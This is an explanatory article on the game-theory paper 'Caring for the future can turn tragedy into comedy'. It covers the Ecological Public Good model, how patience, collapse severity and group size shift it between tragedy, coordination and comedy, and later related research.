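# "Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy" (Barfuss et al., PNAS 2020): the model, its reception and its bearing on AI agents

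## The question the paper asks and the model it builds

*Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* is a paper in game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide. Wolfram Barfuss, Jonathan Donges, Vítor Vasconcelos, Jürgen Kurths and Simon Levin published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) on 9 June 2020. It developed from one chapter of Barfuss's doctoral dissertation, *Learning dynamics and decision paradigms in social-ecological dilemmas*, and from research networks linking the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research with Princeton University and the Stockholm Resilience Centre.

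Climate change motivates the paper. Every country gains when greenhouse gas emissions fall, but each pays for its own cuts, so each has a reason to leave the cutting to others. Researchers had long recognized short-sightedness and uncertainty as obstacles to cooperation. Barfuss and colleagues wanted to know how these obstacles interact with the timing, length and severity of a collapse and with the number of actors who share the risk.

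Barfuss et al. found that if the collapse is severe and distant enough, more concern for the future can by itself turn a tragedy of the commons, in which each actor always does best by defecting, into a coordination problem, in which each does best by matching the others. It can even produce a "comedy", in which each always does best by cooperating. They also found conditions under which strong concern for the future does not produce a comedy. The actors stand for cities, states or unions of states, according to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Collaboration in uncertain times can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020), and cooperation stands for policies such as cutting emissions or enlarging carbon sinks.

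### The dilemma without an environment

In this model, an actor cooperates by giving up some of its own payoff to benefit the group, and defects by not doing so. Barfuss (2024), in *Supplementary Information for Collective Cooperative Intelligence*, uses the psychologist Robyn Dawes's definition of a social dilemma, in which everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect, but any cooperator would gain by switching to defection, whatever the others do.

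The standard example is the public goods game. Each of N actors either puts an amount c into a common pot or keeps it. The contributions grow by a synergy factor f, and the whole group splits the result equally, defectors included. If N_c actors cooperate, a defector receives f·c·N_c/N and a cooperator receives the same amount minus c. Take two actors, a cost of 5 and a synergy factor of 1.2, the values in Barfuss's supplement and in pyCRLD's *Ecological Public Good*, the documentation of the software that implements the model. Each contribution of 5 becomes 6, and 3 of that goes to each actor. The payoffs to one actor are then:

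| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1 | −2 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 0 |

An actor gets 2 more by defecting, whatever the other actor does. Against a cooperator, defecting brings 3 instead of 1, a gain called greed. Against a defector, it brings 0 instead of −2, a gain called fear. Two self-interested actors therefore both defect and get 0 each, when they could have had 1 each by cooperating.

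Barfuss (2025), in *Collective Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Sustainability Economics*, writes b for the benefit that one contribution brings to every member, and the tragedy arises whenever b < c < N·b. In the table, b is 3, c is 5 and N·b is 6, so the condition holds. With the same synergy factor, a larger group lowers each member's return from contributing. Among ten actors, a cooperator gets back only 0.60 from its contribution of 5.

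### What earlier theory offered

Garrett Hardin, whose 1968 essay made the phrase "tragedy of the commons" famous, saw two solutions, a central authority or private ownership. Barfuss considers neither available for planetary commons such as a stable climate. Elinor Ostrom and others showed that communities can govern local commons from the bottom up, with the help of social reciprocity, but Barfuss thinks this is difficult to scale to the globe.

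In game theory, patience is central to why reciprocity works. Suppose the two actors in the table meet repeatedly, and each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. The discount factor γ, which ranges from 0 to just under 1, is the weight an actor gives to the next step's reward relative to this step's. Defecting earns 3 once and 0 from then on, while continuing to cooperate earns 1 at every step, which is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Cooperating is better if 1/(1 − γ) exceeds 3, that is, if γ exceeds 2/3.

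The folk theorem generalizes this. Roughly, if players are patient enough and can see what happened before, repeated play can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the others could hold that player down to. The punishment comes later, so it deters only players who care about the future. The theorem does not guarantee cooperation, because everyone defecting forever remains an equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no single player gains by departing) however patient the players are.

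Reciprocity also demands a lot of actors. If they respond to the whole history of play, they have to keep track of it and observe what everyone else did, and Barfuss gives both as reasons for studying simpler strategies. In a group of more than two, withdrawing cooperation in response to one defector also hurts the members who cooperated.

Another line of work made the danger part of the game. Manfred Milinski and colleagues ran the first collective-risk experiment in 2008, and *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes its design. Six people started with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, all players kept what they had left. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability that the experimenters set at 10, 50 or 90 percent.

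If the players split the target equally, each pays €20 and keeps €20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each player can expect €36 at a risk of 10 percent, €20 at 50 percent and €4 at 90 percent. So a group has a clear financial reason to reach the target only at the highest risk, and even then only about half of the groups reached it. According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, contributions rose with the risk, but most groups missed the target by a small margin. A near miss is about the worst outcome for the players, because they have paid and still face the loss.

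Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco followed in 2011 with a mathematical model in which people face the same kind of situation and imitate whoever is doing well. They found that a high risk of collective failure can lead a population out of the tragedy, especially when people decide in small groups.

Collective-risk games differ from the ordinary public goods game because the group is trying to prevent a loss and must meet a target to do so. *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change* also draws this contrast. But in Milinski's experiment, the group faces the danger only once, at the end, and nothing follows it. Such a game cannot represent the difference between a collapse next year and one in fifty years, or between temporary damage and damage that lasts for millennia.

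### The Ecological Public Good

Most theoretical studies of cooperation had used games with effectively one environmental state: the actors' choices changed their payoffs but never the game they would play next. Barfuss and colleagues used a stochastic game instead. Such a game has several states, and the players' actions affect the chance of moving from one to another. Theirs, the Ecological Public Good, has a prosperous state and a degraded one. Barfuss (2024), in *Dynamic Interactions*, a chapter of a university course, sets out the rules, which come to this:

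1. In the prosperous state, all N actors choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect.
2. The environment then collapses with probability (N_d/N)·q_c, where N_d is the number of defectors and q_c is the collapse leverage, the chance of collapse when everyone defects.
3. If there is no collapse, the actors receive the public goods payoffs. If there is one, each actor receives the collapse impact m instead, normally a negative number, whether that actor cooperated or not.
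4. In the degraded state every actor receives m at every step. The environment returns to prosperity with recovery probability p_r per step, whatever the actors do, and they still receive m on the step in which it recovers.

These rules simplify the problem in three ways. If everyone cooperates, the chance of collapse is zero, so the model has no background risk. Each defector adds the same q_c/N to that chance, so there is no threshold like Milinski's €120. Past defection also doesn't raise the risk, so after forty years of universal defection the chance of collapse in the next year is the same as it was at the start. That assumption is generous, because carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere.

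The most important restriction for the paper's claim is that the actors use Markov strategies, which depend only on the current state of the environment. An actor may decide to cooperate while the environment is prosperous, but cannot decide to cooperate only with those who cooperated last time. That rules out the cooperate-until-betrayed strategy described above, along with tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. The actors also cannot make agreements, and they cannot punish one another in the degraded state, because nothing they do there changes anyone's payoff or the chance of recovery. Any cooperation must therefore come from the environment and from the actors' regard for their own later payoffs. The only possible punishment for defection is collapse, which harms cooperators and defectors alike, whereas in the folk theorem the other players carry out the punishment.

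Part of the problem would remain even with nobody else involved. In *Sequential Decisions*, Barfuss (2025) describes a single actor who can take 0.8 per step safely, or take 1.0 and run a 10 percent risk of collapse into a state that yields nothing. In that state, the actor has a 5 percent chance of recovery per step, but only if it acts cautiously. The risky choice brings 0.9 on average in the coming step, so an actor with no regard for the future takes it. When later steps are counted, the safe choice becomes the better one above a γ of about 0.57. This actor bears the whole consequence of the decision, whereas a cooperator in the Ecological Public Good removes only a 1/N share of the collapse leverage, and the rest depends on the others.

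### What the discount factor measures

Each actor tries to maximize the expected discounted sum of its own rewards,

$$G = R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots$$

where R_0 is this step's reward, R_1 the next step's and so on. Multiplying the sum by (1 − γ) puts it on the same scale as a single payoff, so that mutual cooperation forever is worth 1, as in the table. "Caring for the future" has a narrow sense here. The actors attach weight to their own later payoffs, and nothing in the model requires them to care about other actors or about future generations.

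If one step is a year, γ converts into an annual discount rate of 1/γ − 1. A γ of 0.99 is a rate of about 1 percent, and a γ of 0.96 is a rate of about 4.2 percent. The two numbers look close, but they describe very different actors:

| | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.96 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual discount rate | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| Weight of a payoff 50 years away | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Weight of a payoff 100 years away | 0.37 | 0.02 |
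| Total weight of all years, this one included | 100 | 25 |

Barfuss also reads γ as the probability that the actor will still be around to experience the next reward. A government that sees a 4 percent chance each year of losing office, and cares about nothing after that, behaves like an actor with γ = 0.96. On either reading, γ means little unless we know how long each time step is. A γ of 0.99 per month is a discount rate of almost 13 percent a year.

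### Setting the numbers for the climate

The course chapter applies the model to global sustainability, with each step equal to one year, and Barfuss describes the resulting plot as a precise reproduction of the 2020 result. The chapter sets the collapse leverage q_c to 0.02, based on an estimate by Johan Rockström and colleagues (2017) that about 50 years remain to avert a collapse under business as usual. It converts this estimate into a 1 in 50 chance of collapse per year when everyone defects. At that constant rate, the average wait is 50 years, but collapse comes within 35 years about half the time and takes more than 50 years about a third of the time. If only one of two actors defects, the average wait doubles to 100 years.

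In the chapter, Barfuss bases the chance of recovery on *Trajectories of the Earth System in the Anthropocene* (Steffen, Rockström and colleagues, 2018), which examines whether warming could set off self-amplifying feedbacks that carry the planet to a tipping point. Barfuss takes from it a possible lock-in lasting up to millennia and sets p_r at 0.0001, which gives an average recovery time of 10,000 years. That is a long reading of "millennia", but an actor with γ = 0.99 would treat collapse as close to permanent even if recovery took 1,000 years on average. A payoff that begins with recovery would then be worth about 9 percent of the same payoff beginning at the collapse, compared with about 1 percent when recovery takes 10,000 years.

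The chapter gives no comparable empirical source for the cost of 5 or the synergy factor of 1.2. However, only the ratios between payoffs matter, so m can be compared with the cost. With m = −5, a year in the degraded state is as bad as bearing the full cost of cooperation and getting nothing back. The chapter then varies m and γ.

With these numbers and m = −5, an actor whose single partner cooperates receives 1 in a year by cooperating, with no risk. Defecting brings 3 with probability 0.99 and −5 with probability 0.01, or 2.92 on average. Over a single year, defecting therefore yields 1.92 more than cooperating, almost the same advantage as in the game without an environment. But it also carries a 1 percent chance of replacing a payoff of 1 a year with −5 a year, possibly for thousands of years.

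## How concern for the future changes the incentive to cooperate

Whether that risk outweighs the yearly gain depends on how much the later years count. Suppose each actor makes the same choice in every prosperous year. The yearly chance of collapse, p, and the payoff in a year without collapse, u, are then constant. Write V for the long-run value of being in the prosperous state and W for the value of being in the degraded one, both on the scale of a single year's payoff. Each value is a weighted average of this year's expected payoff and the value of the state in which the environment will be next year:

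$$V = (1-\gamma)\,[(1-p)u + pm] + \gamma\,[(1-p)V + pW]$$

$$W = (1-\gamma)\,m + \gamma\,[p_r V + (1-p_r)W]$$

Solving the second equation for W and substituting it into the first gives

$$V = \frac{A(1-p)u + pm(1+\gamma p_r)}{A+\gamma p}, \qquad A = 1-\gamma(1-p_r)$$

The quantity A is small when actors are patient and recovery is slow. Its main use is in the ratio γ/A, which is the effective number of degraded years an actor counts after the year of the collapse. Later years count for less because the actor discounts them and the environment may have recovered by then. If recovery takes 10,000 years on average, an actor with γ = 0.96 counts about 24 degraded years and an actor with γ = 0.99 counts about 98.

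### Two actors and a severe collapse

Take the climate numbers from the previous section, but with m = −6, so that a degraded year is slightly worse than before. If both actors cooperate, p is 0 and u is 1. If one defects, p is 0.01, and in a year without collapse the defector gets 3 and the cooperator −2. If both defect, p is 0.02 and u is 0. The formula then gives these long-run values to one actor:

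| γ | Both cooperate | Defect against a cooperator | Cooperate against a defector | Both defect | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 1.49 | −2.67 | −1.74 | Tragedy |
| 0.98 | 1 | −0.01 | −3.34 | −3.02 | Coordination |
| 0.995 | 1 | −2.98 | −4.66 | −4.80 | Comedy |

Greed and fear are now differences in long-run value rather than in a single year's payoff. At γ = 0.95 both are positive, since an actor gains 0.49 by defecting against a cooperator (greed) and 0.93 by defecting against a defector (fear). Defection is better whatever the other actor does, so the only equilibrium is mutual defection.

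At γ = 0.98, greed is gone. An actor whose partner cooperates would get about 0 instead of 1 by defecting, so mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium. Fear remains, because an actor whose partner defects still does 0.31 better by defecting too, so mutual defection is also an equilibrium. Each actor therefore does best by doing what it expects the other to do.

At γ = 0.995, fear also disappears, because cooperating is better even against a defector, though only by 0.14. Mutual defection is therefore no longer an equilibrium, and neither actor needs to trust the other to benefit from cooperating.

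In *Strategic Interactions*, another chapter of the university course, Barfuss also sorts games by the signs of greed and fear and gives their more common names. Tragedy is the prisoner's dilemma, coordination is the stag hunt and comedy is the harmony game. In a fourth case, divergence or chicken, greed is present but fear is not, so one actor cooperates while the other exploits it. This never happens with two actors and the payoffs used here, because greed always disappears at a milder collapse than fear does. In a very large group, the formulas allow a narrow band of divergence, but only for actors with γ below about 0.5.

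The regimes change where greed or fear is exactly zero. Setting the two relevant values of V equal and solving for m gives the critical curves, which for these numbers are

$$m_{\text{greed}} = \frac{\gamma - 197A}{1+\gamma p_r}, \qquad m_{\text{fear}} = -\frac{198\,(A+0.02\gamma)}{1+\gamma p_r}$$

Greed disappears when m is below the first value, and fear when m is below the second. At m = −6, greed disappears at γ ≈ 0.965 and fear at γ ≈ 0.990. The game is then a tragedy at discount rates above about 3.7 percent a year and a comedy at rates below about 1.1 percent. At m = −5, the thresholds rise to 0.970 and 0.995.

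Barfuss solves the same equations symbolically in *Dynamic Interactions* and gets longer expressions that reduce to these. The example in pyCRLD is another check. Its collapse is milder but much quicker (m = −4, q_c = 0.2), recovery takes about ten years, γ is 0.9, and the documentation classes the regime as coordination. For those values, the formulas give a greed threshold of −2.1 and a fear threshold of −6.1. The example's m of −4 falls between them, which is consistent with coordination, although the example also lets the actors choose an action in the degraded state.

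### Why greed goes before fear

The thresholds are easier to understand through a single year's decision. With m = −6, defecting against a cooperator for a year gains an actor 1.91 on average. It also brings a 1 percent chance that the following years yield −6 instead of 1, a loss of 7 a year. The expected loss is therefore 0.07 per following year, which takes about 27 years to cancel the gain. An actor with γ = 0.965 gives all future years combined the weight of about 27 undiscounted years.

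Against a defector, defecting for a year gains 1.92, almost as much as against a cooperator, and adds almost the same risk of collapse, but the actor has less to lose from one. Cooperating loses 2 in every prosperous year, and the partner's defection keeps a collapse likely even if the actor cooperates. At the point where fear disappears, the prosperous state is worth about −4 a year to the actor, and a collapse would lower that to −6. Because only 2 a year is at stake instead of 7, the actor has to count about 94 degraded years for cooperating to be as good as defecting, which requires γ ≈ 0.990.

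Both thresholds are far above the 2/3 that was enough to sustain cooperation when each actor punished the other's defection. A partner who retaliates always does so on the next step, but the environment responds to a single defector only once in a hundred years on average.

Fear can disappear only because one actor's cooperation lowers the risk by itself. In *Strategic Interactions*, Barfuss describes a game in which each player can pay €250 to abate, which brings everyone €100, and everyone loses €350 unless all abate. A player gains €200 by abating if everyone else does. If even one other player pollutes, abating costs a net €150 and does not prevent the €350 loss. A threshold of this kind therefore turns a tragedy into a coordination game but cannot turn it into a comedy.

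Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, reach a similar result for a two-player game with a productive and a degraded state. Any defection leads to the degraded state, and only mutual cooperation restores the productive one. Cooperation in both states is stable when γ exceeds c/(b_A − b_B), where c is the cost of cooperating and b_A and b_B are the benefits it brings to the other player in the productive and the degraded state. Players can therefore be less patient when degradation destroys more of the benefit. But permanent defection remains an equilibrium, because a lone cooperator can neither prevent the degradation nor reverse it.

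Because the actors must coordinate, whether they cooperate also depends on their past behavior. Suppose two actors with m = −6 start out short-sighted and defecting, and slowly come to care more about the future. Cooperation becomes possible when γ passes 0.965, but neither actor has a reason to start cooperating alone until γ reaches 0.990. If they then come to care less about the future, cooperation can survive until γ falls to 0.965. Barfuss showed this pattern in slides for a 2025 workshop, with an abrupt transition as agents care more about the future and hysteresis (a return along a different path) as they care less.

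### When patience is not enough

These results depend on a long-lasting collapse. If recovery takes ten years on average (p_r = 0.1) and everything else stays the same, even an actor with γ close to 1 expects only about ten degraded years. Greed then remains at every γ unless m is below about −17, a loss more than three times the full cost of cooperating, and fear remains unless m is below about −21.6. With m = −6, greed remains at every γ if the average recovery takes less than about 27 years, and fear does if it takes less than about 94.

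The yearly payoff in the degraded state, m, also matters independently of recovery time. With 10,000-year recovery, sufficiently patient actors escape the tragedy if m is at all below zero, but they never reach comedy unless m is below about −4. A simplified calculation that treats the collapse as permanent and ignores discounting shows why. An actor whose partner defects can expect 49 full years of prosperity at a payoff of 0 if it defects too, or 99 years at −2 if it cooperates. Cooperating therefore lowers its total payoff during prosperity by 198 and delays the degraded state by 50 years, which is worthwhile only if each degraded year is worse than −3.96.

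Barfuss stressed this limit in the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) announcement, *Caring for the future is key for cooperation to prevent climate collapse* (2020). Barfuss said that even decision-makers who care strongly about the future may not join international cooperation if they think the damage is mild.

The expected damage can also differ between actors. Suppose that γ is 0.99 and that one actor (the believer) expects m = −5 while the other (the doubter) expects m = −0.5. At this γ, greed disappears when m is below −1.0, and fear when m is below −5.9. The doubter therefore defects whatever the believer does. The believer would have cooperated with a cooperator, but does better by defecting because the doubter defects. *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* claims that polarized beliefs about climate change can threaten global agreements, and this example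 gives a simple mechanism for that claim.

Short-sighted actors can still have an incentive to cooperate if the damage is severe enough. At γ = 0.9, a discount rate of 11 percent, mutual cooperation between two actors is stable if m is below about −19. Barfuss's dissertation, *Learning dynamics and decision paradigms in social-ecological dilemmas*, likewise reports that cooperation can survive considerable short-sightedness, but only if the expected damage is large.

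An imminent collapse has a similar effect. If q_c were above 0.5, so that universal defection would bring collapse within two years on average, then with m = −6 the game would be a comedy even for actors who care only about the current year. Concern for the future can change the regime only if the collapse is too distant to deter short-sighted actors by itself, which is probably why the paper's abstract refers to a "time-distant" collapse. For a given γ below 1, though, a more distant collapse is harder to prevent, because each year of defection adds less to the risk.

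At the other extreme, the group as a whole may have no reason to avoid a collapse. The boundary is where mutual cooperation and mutual defection have the same long-run value:

$$m_{\text{dilemma}} = \frac{c(f-1)(A+\gamma q_c)}{q_c(1+\gamma p_r)}$$

This boundary is always positive, because mutual defection brings 0 before the collapse and mutual cooperation brings 1. At γ = 0.99 it is about 1.5, so the group would do better by letting the collapse happen only if the degraded state brought more than full cooperation does. Barfuss's plot in *Dynamic Interactions* labels the whole area above m = 0 "Collapse avoidance suboptimal". That label is a little too broad, because the group still does better by cooperating when m is between 0 and the boundary. The dissertation also describes a regime in which agents would rather collapse together than cooperate in a prosperous environment. Under the rules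 used here, actors have that preference only above the boundary. For any negative m, everyone would be better off if all cooperated, and only individual incentives prevent it.

Barfuss, Donges and Bethge (2024) extend the analysis to a wider theory of commons that can tip from one state to another in *Ecologically-mediated collective action in commons with tipping elements*. They find that several incentive regimes arise without any direct social interaction, and that some of them work against conservation, so a tipping point does not automatically favour cooperation.

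### More actors, weaker incentives

For a group of any size, the same method gives

$$m_{\text{greed}} = \frac{c\left[(f-1)(NA+\gamma q_c) - fA(N-1)\left(1-\frac{q_c}{N}\right)\right]}{q_c(1+\gamma p_r)}$$

$$m_{\text{fear}} = -\frac{c(N-f)\left(1-\frac{N-1}{N}q_c\right)(A+\gamma q_c)}{q_c(1+\gamma p_r)}$$

With the climate numbers and γ = 0.99, the thresholds are:

| Number of actors | Greed disappears below | Fear disappears below |
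|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.0 | −5.9 |
| 3 | −3.5 | −13.3 |
| 4 | −6.0 | −20.6 |
| 10 | −21 | −65 |
| 100 | −248 | −724 |

Adding actors can undo the two-actor comedy. At m = −6, a third actor turns it into a coordination game, and a fourth turns it back into a tragedy, though by a very small margin. With 100 actors, full cooperation still brings each of them 1 a year, but each would have to expect a payoff of −248 in every degraded year before mutual cooperation became stable, and −724 before cooperation became the better choice whatever the others did.

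Dividing both thresholds by N and letting the group grow shows where they settle:

$$\frac{m_{\text{greed}}}{N} \to -\frac{cA}{q_c(1+\gamma p_r)}, \qquad \frac{m_{\text{fear}}}{N} \to -\frac{c(1-q_c)(A+\gamma q_c)}{q_c(1+\gamma p_r)}$$

At γ = 0.99 these limits are about −2.5 and −7.3. They are the "fixed value of collapse impact per actor" in the abstract of *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy*. That phrase is easy to misread because m is already each actor's payoff. If m/N is fixed, the necessary loss to each actor grows in proportion to group size N, and the total loss grows with the square of N.

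Neither limit depends on the synergy factor f. In a large group, an actor gets back almost nothing from its own contribution, so it loses nearly all of c by cooperating. Its cooperation lowers the yearly chance of collapse by q_c/N, which is 0.02 of a percentage point among 100 actors. The collapse has to be enormous to justify giving up 5 a year for so small a reduction. Raising f from 1.2 to 3 would increase the reward for full cooperation from 1 to 10 but move the greed threshold for 100 actors only from −248 to −235. This is surprising because the return on contributions normally decides how hard a public goods game is.

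Extreme patience can still remove greed in a large group if the collapse is close to permanent. For 100 actors and m = −6, this takes a γ of about 0.9998, a discount rate of roughly 0.02 percent a year. Fear is much harder to remove. A lone cooperator among 99 defectors lowers the yearly risk of collapse from 2 to 1.98 percent. If the collapse is permanent, this delays it by about half a year on average, and the cooperator gives up nearly 5 in payoff every year for half a century. Even an actor with γ close to 1 would cooperate only if the payoff in a degraded year were below about −487. With many actors, patience can therefore realistically produce a coordination game at most.

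PIK describes the effect as a diffusion of responsibility and reports a suggestion by Jürgen Kurths, one of the paper's authors, that policy-makers divide negotiations into smaller groups. In the model, if 100 actors form four equal blocs and each bloc decides as one, the incentives are those of a four-actor game, and the greed threshold changes from −248 to −6. If the actors only talk in smaller groups and then decide separately, each still controls a hundredth of the risk, and the incentives stay the same. The model does not include agreements, so it cannot explain how a bloc would hold its members together.

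Geng and colleagues find a strict limit on group size in a related public goods game. The chance of degradation equals the fraction of defectors, and recovery requires everyone to cooperate. If r_A and r_B are the synergy factors in the prosperous and the degraded state, full cooperation among k players is stable only when

$$k < r_A + \gamma\,(r_A - r_B)$$

With synergy factors of 3 and 1, a group of four needs a γ above 0.5 to sustain cooperation, and a group of five cannot sustain it at any γ. The synergy factor matters here at every group size because the only damage is lost synergy. In the Ecological Public Good, by contrast, the modeller can make the collapse impact m as severe as they like, so a severe enough collapse can always offset the effect of a larger group.

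## How the premises have held up in later theory and experiments

These results depend on what the actors believe about the collapse, how patient they remain when facing it, what they know, how the environment recovers and whether people respond to such incentives at all. The abstract of *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* called for experimental tests. So far, mainly Barfuss and various co-authors have extended the model directly, while other researchers have worked on related questions. *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2020 paper but builds a different game. *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (Wang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) studies a closely related problem without citing the 2020 paper. Most of the outside evidence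 is therefore indirect and comes from models and experiments that share only some features of the Ecological Public Good.

### Severe damage, but not for everyone

Cooperation in the model requires actors to expect severe damage, and many do not. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre, Barfuss and colleagues warned that polarized beliefs could undermine global agreements such as the Paris Agreement and the Sustainable Development Goals.

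The earlier example of a believer (m = −5) and a doubter (m = −0.5) also shows how far patience can make up for such a disagreement. The believer will match a cooperator at discount rates below about 3.1 percent a year, but the doubter only at rates below about 0.75 percent. Between these rates, the doubter's belief prevents cooperation. Above 3.1 percent, persuading the doubter would not bring about cooperation, because the believer would defect too.

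*Cooperation and Learning Dynamics under Risk Diversity and Financial Incentives* (Merhej, Santos and colleagues, 2022) studies groups whose members face different risks. It simulates 200 agents that learn by trial and error, becoming more likely to repeat an action the better its past results. Random groups of six play a collective-risk game in which each agent can contribute a tenth of its wealth or nothing. If at least three contribute, the group avoids the disaster. Otherwise, each agent may lose 70 percent of its remaining wealth, and half of the agents face a higher risk of this than the rest.

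When Merhej and colleagues widened the gap in risk between the two halves but kept the average the same, groups reached the target less often. High-risk agents contributed more, but not enough to make up for what low-risk agents withheld. With the payoffs in this simulation, an agent whose risk is below about 9 percent loses by contributing even when its contribution would complete the target. The gap mattered less when the average risk was high. Financial incentives between agents at different risk could also make groups succeed more often than groups with uniform risk.

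This supports the polarization argument only by analogy, because the agents differ in how much they actually stand to lose, not in what they believe. They also play thousands of games and learn from their losses, whereas a government that wrongly doubts climate damage may not find out until the collapse has happened. Better information could persuade a mistaken doubter, but a country that really has little to lose would need some other reason to cooperate, such as payment.

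### Danger and patience

In the model, the discount factor γ and the collapse impact m are separate quantities, so an actor can expect a worse disaster without becoming less patient. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that the two are connected, because people who may not be alive next year have a reason to consume now. Someone who cares only about their own consumption, and faces a yearly risk of death d and a yearly risk of human extinction h, therefore has a discount factor of (1 − d)(1 − h). For someone who cares equally about their descendants, in a family of constant size, the factor is 1 − h, because births make up for individual deaths but not for extinction. As people acknowledge the risk of extinction more, they value the future less and will pay less to prevent extinction.

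A risk of this kind would weaken cooperation in the Ecological Public Good. Two actors with m = −6 and γ = 0.995 are in a comedy. If they also face a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction from an unrelated cause, their effective γ falls to about 0.985 and they have a coordination problem. At 4 percent, their effective γ falls to about 0.955 and they are in a tragedy.

But the actors cannot change these risks. Growiec and Prettner make an exception when people believe that an intervention would lower the risk, and the Ecological Public Good is such a case, because each actor's cooperation makes collapse less likely. Even if collapse meant extinction, and we gave extinction a payoff of 0 forever, greed would disappear at a γ of about 0.995, because an actor with a cooperating partner has a payoff of 1 a year to protect. Fear would remain at every γ, because mutual defection also has a payoff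 of 0, which leaves nothing to protect.

The model still contains part of the paradox, because a defecting partner creates risk that leaves an actor with less to protect. With more defectors, any single actor controls less of the danger.

Growiec and Prettner's argument is theoretical, and they do not measure whether people become less patient when they learn about extinction risks. If people do, warnings about danger could backfire unless people also believe in a remedy. The PIK announcement recommended more research on climate damage, positive visions of the future, and communication showing that cooperation is possible. The last of these would matter most if Growiec and Prettner are right.

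Heijnen and Dam (2016), in *Catastrophe and cooperation*, found that patience can make an agreement harder to sustain. In their model, countries spend part of their production on abatement, which lowers the chance of a permanent catastrophe. If a country breaks the agreement, the others punish it by abating less. In their example with five countries, the catastrophe destroys between 5 percent of production in the least exposed country and 20 percent in the most exposed. With a discount factor of γ = 0.8, the harshest punishment can enforce the abatement that maximizes total welfare, but above γ = 0.99996 it no longer can.

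The folk theorem does not apply here, because countries can punish each other only before the catastrophe, which eventually comes however much they abate. This limits how much harm any punishment can do.

The welfare-maximizing scheme also requires larger payments as γ rises. Each country would pay 2.2 percent of its production at γ = 0.8, and solving Heijnen and Dam's equation for γ close to 1 gives about 6.2 percent. At that rate, the least exposed country would pay more to avoid the catastrophe than it would lose from it. By the same equation, its payment passes 5 percent at a γ of about 0.983, which suggests that the scheme fails well before γ reaches 0.99996.

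The Ecological Public Good gives a different result because its actors are identical and full cooperation removes the risk of collapse. Patient actors therefore have permanent prosperity to protect, and none of them loses more by cooperating than it would lose in a collapse. Heijnen and Dam's model also has a version without punishment, which is closer to the setting of Barfuss and colleagues. In that version, the incentive to abate, for a given total abatement, is proportional to γp′/(1 − γp), which always increases with γ. Here p is the chance of avoiding the catastrophe in one period, and p′ is the rate at which additional abatement raises that chance. Patience is a problem in their model only when countries try to enforce an ambitious agreement on members with little at stake.

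The two models also differ in how faster recovery affects cooperation. When Heijnen and Dam make the catastrophe reversible and remove discounting, countries can sustain the welfare-maximizing scheme if the catastrophe lasts 20 periods on average, but not if it lasts 100. With the shorter catastrophe, the scheme requires abatement of 3.9 percent of production instead of 5.4 percent, which the least exposed country will accept. In the Ecological Public Good, a shorter collapse makes cooperation harder because every actor loses less from it.

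### What the actors know

Real actors may not know whether their environment has already tipped. In the Ecological Public Good, this does no harm, because actions in the degraded state have no effect, so an actor who cannot tell the states apart can behave as if the environment were still prosperous. Knowing how likely, severe and long a collapse would be is more important and much harder.

In other games, not knowing the state can change whether actors cooperate. *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty* (Barfuss and Mann, 2022) simulated two learning agents who face either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt with equal probability and receive a noisy signal of which game it is. A little noise lowered their rewards, but above a critical level, cooperation in both games became a stable outcome. Agents who cannot distinguish the games have to choose one action for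 both, and the stag hunt can make cooperation worthwhile overall.

This worked only when both agents were equally uncertain. When one knew which game it was playing, it defected in every prisoner's dilemma while the other kept cooperating. Ignorance would therefore be a fragile basis for cooperation between countries, since each would gain from having better information than the others. The agents' actions do not influence which game comes next, so the discount factor does not affect this result.

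The same work gives a reason to doubt that caring more about the future always helps a learner. One agent had to find a rewarding square on a small grid and avoid a harmful one beside it, but could sense only whether there were walls to its east and west. It did better with γ = 0.4 and more random exploration than with γ = 0.99 and less exploration. An agent that could see its exact position did better with the higher γ. Barfuss and Mann suggest that distant rewards are a poor guide for an agent that doesn't know where it is.

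In a harvesting task, however, some simplified views of the resource led agents to act as if they were more patient than their discount factor implied. The gain in reward was only about 1 percent.

Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues (2023) studied the question more systematically in *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*. In their games, two players move between a more and a less rewarding prisoner's dilemma, react to each other's last move, and tend to imitate strategies that earn more. In one example, a cooperator gives up 1 unit of payoff, and the other player gains 1.8 in the better state or 1.3 in the worse one. Any defection sends both players to the worse state for a round. Players learned to cooperate when they knew which state they were in, but mostly defected when they did not.

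Across 64 games with predictable transitions, information made no difference in 21 and increased cooperation in a clear majority of the rest. Ignorance could bring a sizable advantage in only two games. But when Kleshnina and colleagues added chance, they found an exception that resembles a slow environmental recovery. Any defection degraded the environment, and each round of mutual cooperation had only a 20 percent chance of restoring it. Informed players often adopted a strategy that defected again if a round of mutual cooperation had not yet restored the environment, which made it easier for less cooperative strategies to spread.

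These results come from players who reciprocate and do not discount the future, so we cannot infer from them how information would affect the actors in the 2020 model.

### How environments tip and recover

In their 2024 preprint on commons with tipping elements, Barfuss and colleagues removed the public goods game and kept the environment. Barfuss describes the model in a course exercise, *Ex: Dynamic Interactions*. Two actors each choose between conserving the environment and using it intensively, which brings a higher private benefit. Neither actor's choice affects the other's immediate benefit. They affect each other only because each one who chooses intensive use adds half of the collapse leverage.

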